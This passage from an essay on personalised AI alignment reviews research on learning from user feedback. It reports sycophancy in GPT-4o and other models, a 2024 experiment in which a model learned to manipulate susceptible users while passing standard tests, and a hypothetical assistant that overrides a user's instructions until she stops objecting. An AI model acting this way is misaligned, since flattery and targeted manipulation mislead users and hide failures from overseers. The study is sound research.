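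They then took the cases in which only the rewrite based on the complaint had solved the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which version was better. It chose that rewrite in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B, with ties counted as wrong. In a related analysis, rewrites without feedback made more changes to style, and the judge seemed to favor those changes.

The gains are less certain than they look. A language model judged each problem by whether the new answer addressed the complaint, which favours the version written with access to that complaint. On the real conversations, its judgements agreed with a human annotator's only slightly better than chance (0.24 on the same kind of scale as above, compared with 0.81 for the artificial errors). The experiment also tested rewriting rather than training, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the result to carry over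 to training.

They kept only the 47.9% of feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, but the rest matters most for personalised alignment. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. That correction is noise for a model that serves everybody, but a personal assistant needs to learn it. An evaluator that doesn't know the user is vegan has no reason to prefer the vegan recipe, so the usual automatic scoring will tend to undervalue responses even when they follow personal corrections perfectly.

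### People who leave without a correction

A deeper limitation of feedback logs is that people who give up leave no correction. Someone who closes the window may have got what she needed or decided the assistant was hopeless, and the log looks the same in both cases.

The missing complaints matter because people are probably more likely to complain about some kinds of failure than others. Suppose 100 users get an answer that is too long and 100 get one they can't follow. If 40 of the first group complain but only 5 of the second do, because it is embarrassing to admit, then 40 of the 45 complaints will be about length. A system that learns from them will shorten its answers and may make them even harder to follow. More data of the same kind would increase the system's confidence without correcting the error.

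To correct for this, a developer would need to know how often people complain about each kind of failure, which can't be worked out from the log. Asking a random sample of users how a conversation went, including those who left early, would give an estimate. But it would interrupt people who had nothing to say, and those who had given up on the product might not reply.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

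Even when people make a correction, a product may barely respond to it. Ricks and McCrosky tested this for the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). They studied YouTube's controls for rejecting a recommended video, using data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that recorded more than 500 million recommendations.

It also added a button for rejecting a video. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. Assistants judged the similarity of more than 40,000 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest.

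| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

After someone pressed "Not interested" on YouTube, about nine in ten unwanted recommendations still appeared. In an accompanying survey, more than a third of people who had used YouTube's controls said their recommendations hadn't changed at all.

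YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because blocking them could create echo chambers. The objection has some merit, since a person who rejects one video about a war may still want to hear about the war. But a user who clicks "Not interested" can't say whether they mean the video, the channel or the subject. The button with the clearest meaning, "Don't recommend channel", was also the most effective.

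The percentages are for YouTube in 2022. Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one form of recommendation that doesn't rely on profiling. This lets users avoid recommendations based on an inaccurate profile, but not correct the profile. In November 2025, YouTube also began testing a home feed that users could adjust by typing what they wanted to see. Assistants such as ChatGPT routinely accept typed corrections, so users can at least say how broadly a correction should apply. A randomised test like Mozilla's would show how well the assistants follow these corrections.

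### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Feedback can also have too much influence. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. Over the weekend it became clear that the new version was too agreeable, so OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

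OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which a user's stored memories increased the flattery, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

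The tests before release didn't prevent the mistake. Standard evaluations and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release included none specifically for sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the good results. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether people like the answers is unlikely to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to give answers that people like.

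The ratings came from many users and shaped a single model, so even someone who had never rated an answer got the same flattering assistant. The episode is therefore evidence about pooled approval. It doesn't show what happens when a system learns from one person's corrections, which controlled experiments on sycophancy would have to test. In its first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI reminded people that they could shape ChatGPT's behavior with custom instructions, and said it was working on ways for them to influence a conversation by giving feedback during it.

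## When learning from feedback produces flattery or shifts the preference itself

After a few months, a person may correct her assistant much less often than at first. The obvious explanation is that the assistant now has a better model of what she wants, but there are at least three others.

The number of corrections a person makes depends on how many requests she makes, what share of the answers she dislikes, and what share of those she objects to. Someone who makes 100 requests a month, dislikes 30% of the answers and objects to 40% of those makes 12 corrections. If that falls to six, the assistant may have halved its mistakes. It may instead have learned to please her with answers that are no more useful. She may be making fewer requests or objecting less often because she has given up. Or her preference may have moved towards what the assistant produces, so that the same answers now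 satisfy her.

The number of corrections can't distinguish these explanations, but other evidence can help. If the assistant has a better model of her, it should also predict which of two texts by other people she would prefer. If it has only learned to please her, its answers should get worse where she is mistaken, even if she rates them highly. If her preference has changed, she should choose differently when she sees a pair of answers she judged at the start. If she has given up, she will probably use the assistant less, or for fewer things. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed flattery, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks.

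### Flattery from a profile and from a long conversation

Adding information about the user to a model's prompt can make the model more sycophantic, even without further training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 US students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. Five models then answered ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a model-written profile based on those conversations. GPT-4o classified an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

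| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a far larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations it came from. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations written by a model raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models.

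The students also rated how closely explanations of government policy matched their own politics. On average, their conversations didn't bring the explanations closer to their politics, but they did when the model had inferred those politics accurately. It is hard to separate personalisation from sycophancy in this mirroring.

A larger experiment varied the profile and the conversation separately. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages for artificial personas, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a doubtful claim. They measured how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching persona directly before the message raised that rate by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A conversation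 with a persona, about as long as a short book, raised the rate by only 1.7 to 2.6 points.

Much of that gap seems to come from length and position. A technical conversation of the same length, with nothing personal in it, lowered the rate by 1.5 points. Conversations with a persona added 3.2 to 4.0 points compared with the technical conversation alone, and a profile followed by the technical conversation added 3.9. At equal length, the two sources had about the same effect. Products often put a short profile close to the user's request, which is where it did most harm in this experiment. The effect may differ in size in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote each message to suit the persona in the profile.

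A model can be more likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief when it works from extracted memories than when it reads the whole conversation. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, and later asked the model a question on which that belief would lead to a wrong answer. On moral questions with widely agreed answers, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's view 5.7% of the time when it read the whole conversation, and 18% to 41% of the time with memories extracted by three commercial systems. The rates were much lower on science and medical questions, at 1.1% with the conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% with memories.

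The worst of the three systems, Mem0, mostly recorded what the user had said and dropped the assistant's objections. Its sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken view (44%) or criticised it (42%). When the user then admitted the mistake, that correction reached the memory and the rate fell to 7%. Replacing the extracted memories with a prose summary of similar length, which kept both sides of the conversation, cut the rate from 41% to 13%. Short descriptions don't have to produce this much sycophancy, but they do if they preserve a user's opinions without the reasons to doubt them.

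### Training on users' reactions

Training on ratings can also make a model sycophantic, as happened with the tuned models in PRISM-X. Ordinary ratings seem to reward flattery only modestly. In three collections of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was justified. How much ratings reward flattery evidently depends on who gives them and for what purpose. On mistaken moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while annotators in a project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

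Even a small share of users can teach a model to behave badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on approval from simulated users. Some of these users approved of answers that were bad for them, and their messages contained signs that they were susceptible. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and behaved badly mainly towards them. Standard tests of sycophancy often showed nothing unusual. The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it would happen with real people.

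In a later experiment, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the reactions of simulated users it couldn't tell apart. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these validation-seekers from none to half, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Before training, the model told 34% of the people at fault that they weren't. That figure didn't change after training without validation-seekers, but it rose by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of them in the training group.

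The model also took the side of blameless people more often, which suggests that it had lowered its standard for agreeing with anyone, not lost the ability to tell who was at fault. Explicitly asking for honesty gave people almost no protection, as the rise was 11 points for those who asked and 13 for those who didn't. This is the averaging that Siththaranjan and colleagues' theory predicts when a system learns from people with different, hidden aims.

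When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's aim during training, it behaved more like the model in the 2024 experiment. It sided with users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other users who were at fault less often than before training. Better knowledge of what each user wanted thus shifted the flattery to those who wanted it. Such knowledge doesn't prevent sycophancy if the system tries to satisfy a wish for approval.

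Even an aim that sounds harmless can lead to flattery. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised error rates by about 8 points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user stated a belief. An assistant that learns from one person's corrections to be gentler could develop the same fault. For example, the doctor who wants it to explain her biopsy slowly might also get a more hopeful reading of it, which she didn't ask for.

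### Preferences that form when someone asks

So far, the user has already had a preference, and the system has either learned it or flattered her. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, so the way the question is asked partly determines the preference.

In one experiment, visitors to a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets had an average payoff of nine chips. People chose the two about equally often, but 88% put a higher price on the long shot, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

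Slovic explains this by what each question draws attention to. Someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts too little for the odds, while someone choosing looks mainly at the odds. People's answers also depended on the question when they compared two road-safety programmes. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others filled in a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice.

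A profile and a correction also elicit preferences in different ways. Someone who writes "I like minimal screens" is making a general judgement, while someone who rejects a particular screen is reacting to whatever stands out on it. The two can conflict even if the person described herself honestly and chose carefully. More evidence from either source would then make the system more confident in one answer without showing that the other was wrong.

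Economists eliminated these reversals in some experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A user who answers an assistant's questions every day may also become more consistent, and so easier to predict. This could be because she has worked out what she thinks or because she has settled into the options the assistant keeps offering.

People have some preferences before a machine asks about them. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for years already has a taste for it. Slovic applies the idea that preferences are constructed to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or an operation. In the experiment by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, answering questions had no visible effect on people's average judgements of articles and email addresses. The doctor reading her biopsy report is more likely to construct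 a preference, because she may never have thought about how she would want to hear such news. Slovic cites the philosopher MacLean, who argues that doctors who explain options help to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating. An assistant that explains the biopsy results is in much the same position.

### When the earlier and later self disagree

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider what a system should aim for if its actions can change what the person wants. They write the value of an action as R_θ(s, a, s′), where action a takes the world from situation s to situation s′, and θ is the state of mind from which the person judges the action. The action can also change θ. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every state of mind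 the person could reach.

Suppose Nora tells her assistant to correct only the grammar in her letters. If it does, she stays happy with that. If it rewrites her letters anyway, she objects for two months, then gets used to it and asks for full rewrites from then on. The earlier Nora values a month of grammar corrections at 10 and a month of rewrites at 2. The later Nora values them at 4 and 14. Over a year, the totals are:

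| What the assistant does | Judged by the earlier Nora | Judged by Nora as she is each month | Judged by the later Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar only | 120 | 120 | 48 |
| Rewrites every letter | 24 | 144 | 168 |

Her original description supports grammar corrections, and her latest correction supports rewrites. A system that maximises the sum of her monthly satisfaction would also choose rewrites, because two bad months at 2 and ten good months at 14 add up to 144. It would ignore her instructions until she stopped minding. Her correction log would show several complaints followed by silence, which would look like successful learning.

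Many people would side with the earlier Nora here, but with the later Nora in a different story that can have the same numbers. Suppose she is learning French and tells the assistant to translate everything for her. It answers only in French, she objects for two months, and then she is delighted and wants nothing else. No rule that looks only at the numbers can give both verdicts. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, where changing the story but keeping the mathematical structure can make the same influence seem welcome or sinister.

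The monthly totals also assume that Nora's earlier and later scores are comparable, but nothing she says or does establishes how much weight each should get. If the later scores count for half as much, the rewrites are worth only 74, and the assistant should leave her letters as they are.

Planning less far ahead can remove the system's incentive to change the user, but it can also lead the system to ignore later harm. In this example, the system benefits from changing Nora only if it plans more than six months ahead. But a recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though this erodes the user's trust over time.

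Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a fault in each. Serving the initial preferences can lock people into them. It can also backfire, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, where a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Serving the final preferences leaves the system free to change them. The most cautious proposal allows only actions that every reachable self would prefer to having no assistant. Suppose writing unaided is worth 5 a month to the earlier Nora and 1 to the later one. The rule then forbids a full year of rewrites, which the earlier Nora would score at 24, compared with 60 for writing alone. But it would permit up to seven months of them, and it would restrict the French lessons in the same way. In some of the researchers' own examples, the rule permits the system only to do nothing.

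### Stated wishes, choices and reflection

A dispute about what a personal assistant should serve underlies these results. One view is that it should serve what the person says she wants. This keeps her in charge and lets her plan against her own impulses, as when someone on a diet tells the assistant to refuse later requests for fast food. But people describe themselves badly, and a wish can persist after the reasons for it are gone.

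Following a person's choices corrects some of the mistakes in how she describes her preferences, as when someone wrote a rule about email addresses and then broke it on seeing a counterexample. But choices reflect what appeals to her at the time. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) warns that systems trained on short-term approval learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes. It proposes optimizing for the user's well-being instead.

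A third answer is what she would endorse on reflection, with enough time and information. This fits our intuitions about Nora best, because it lets her reject the rewrites and accept the French. But nobody can observe what she would endorse, and someone has to decide which conditions count as proper reflection. A system that trusts its own guess about her reflective view could use that guess to override almost anything she says.

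Asking people in advance which changes they would welcome partly solves the problem. Gârbacea calls such wishes meta-preferences, and gives the example of people who prefer not to be trapped in a filter bubble. Nora could tell the assistant to push her in French and leave her letters alone. That would settle her case without guessing what she would want on reflection, but her earlier wishes would still override her later ones, and she can't foresee every change. What she would want on reflection seems the best definition of what the assistant should aim for, and her words and choices are evidence of it. Her latest choices are weaker evidence than they appear when the assistant may have caused a change in what she wants.

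### Individual preferences and their limits

Pooled preferences can still fail a minority badly, as the Pell Grant example showed, and Gârbacea points out that the failures add up across different tastes. If people split 60 to 40 on each of directness, formality and detail, and the three tastes are independent, only 22% are in the majority on all three. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, add that a few developers and researchers typically set the norms for hundreds of millions of people with very different values.

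Critics reply that if every user has a different assistant, nobody can hold its developer to a common standard, and that a detailed profile shows a system where someone is easiest to manipulate. Gârbacea answers the first objection by allowing variation only within fixed bounds. She answers the second by saying that pooled training also manipulates people, by making them more alike, and that users should be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. The comparison with pooled training is not very reassuring, because a pooled model pushes everyone in roughly the same direction, which outsiders can detect. The model in the 2024 experiment singled out a few people and still passed the usual tests.

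The more convincing answer is to limit what personalisation can change. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting users adapt a model only within limits set by national or international authorities and by the organisation that provides it. Gârbacea would let users decide tone, length and level of expertise, but would add safeguards for value-laden and emotionally charged subjects. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the protection of third parties from harm would stay fixed, whatever the user prefers.

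Factual accuracy has to stay fixed because wanting a statement to be true is no evidence that it is. If the doctor tells her assistant to stop warning her that two drugs interact, it can shorten the warning, but it shouldn't start saying the drugs are safe together. But if she points it to a newer trial, it should change its answer, because the trial is evidence. Memory systems are poor at making this distinction. When the simulated users in Bensal and colleagues' study were right, what they had said changed the model's wrong answers to correct ones in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. The same mechanism also spread the users' mistakes. A safer system would record that the user believes something, separately from whether it is true.

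Harm to others needs a fixed limit for a different reason. Personalised alignment tries to learn a function, r(x, y, u), that scores an answer for the user alone. If she asks for a message that will deceive her business partner, her satisfaction doesn't reflect his interests, and he never gets to send a correction. Even a perfect model of her preferences would have this gap, so the limit has to come from outside the model.

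The boundary between flattery and legitimate agreement is open to dispute. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to separate false claims from contested ones and from those based on religion or values, where agreeing with the user isn't necessarily an error. An assistant that treated every disagreement as a factual mistake would impose its developer's opinions while claiming to be accurate. An assistant can reasonably follow a user's religious framework when she asks how to observe a fast, and still tell her that the fast is dangerous with her medication.
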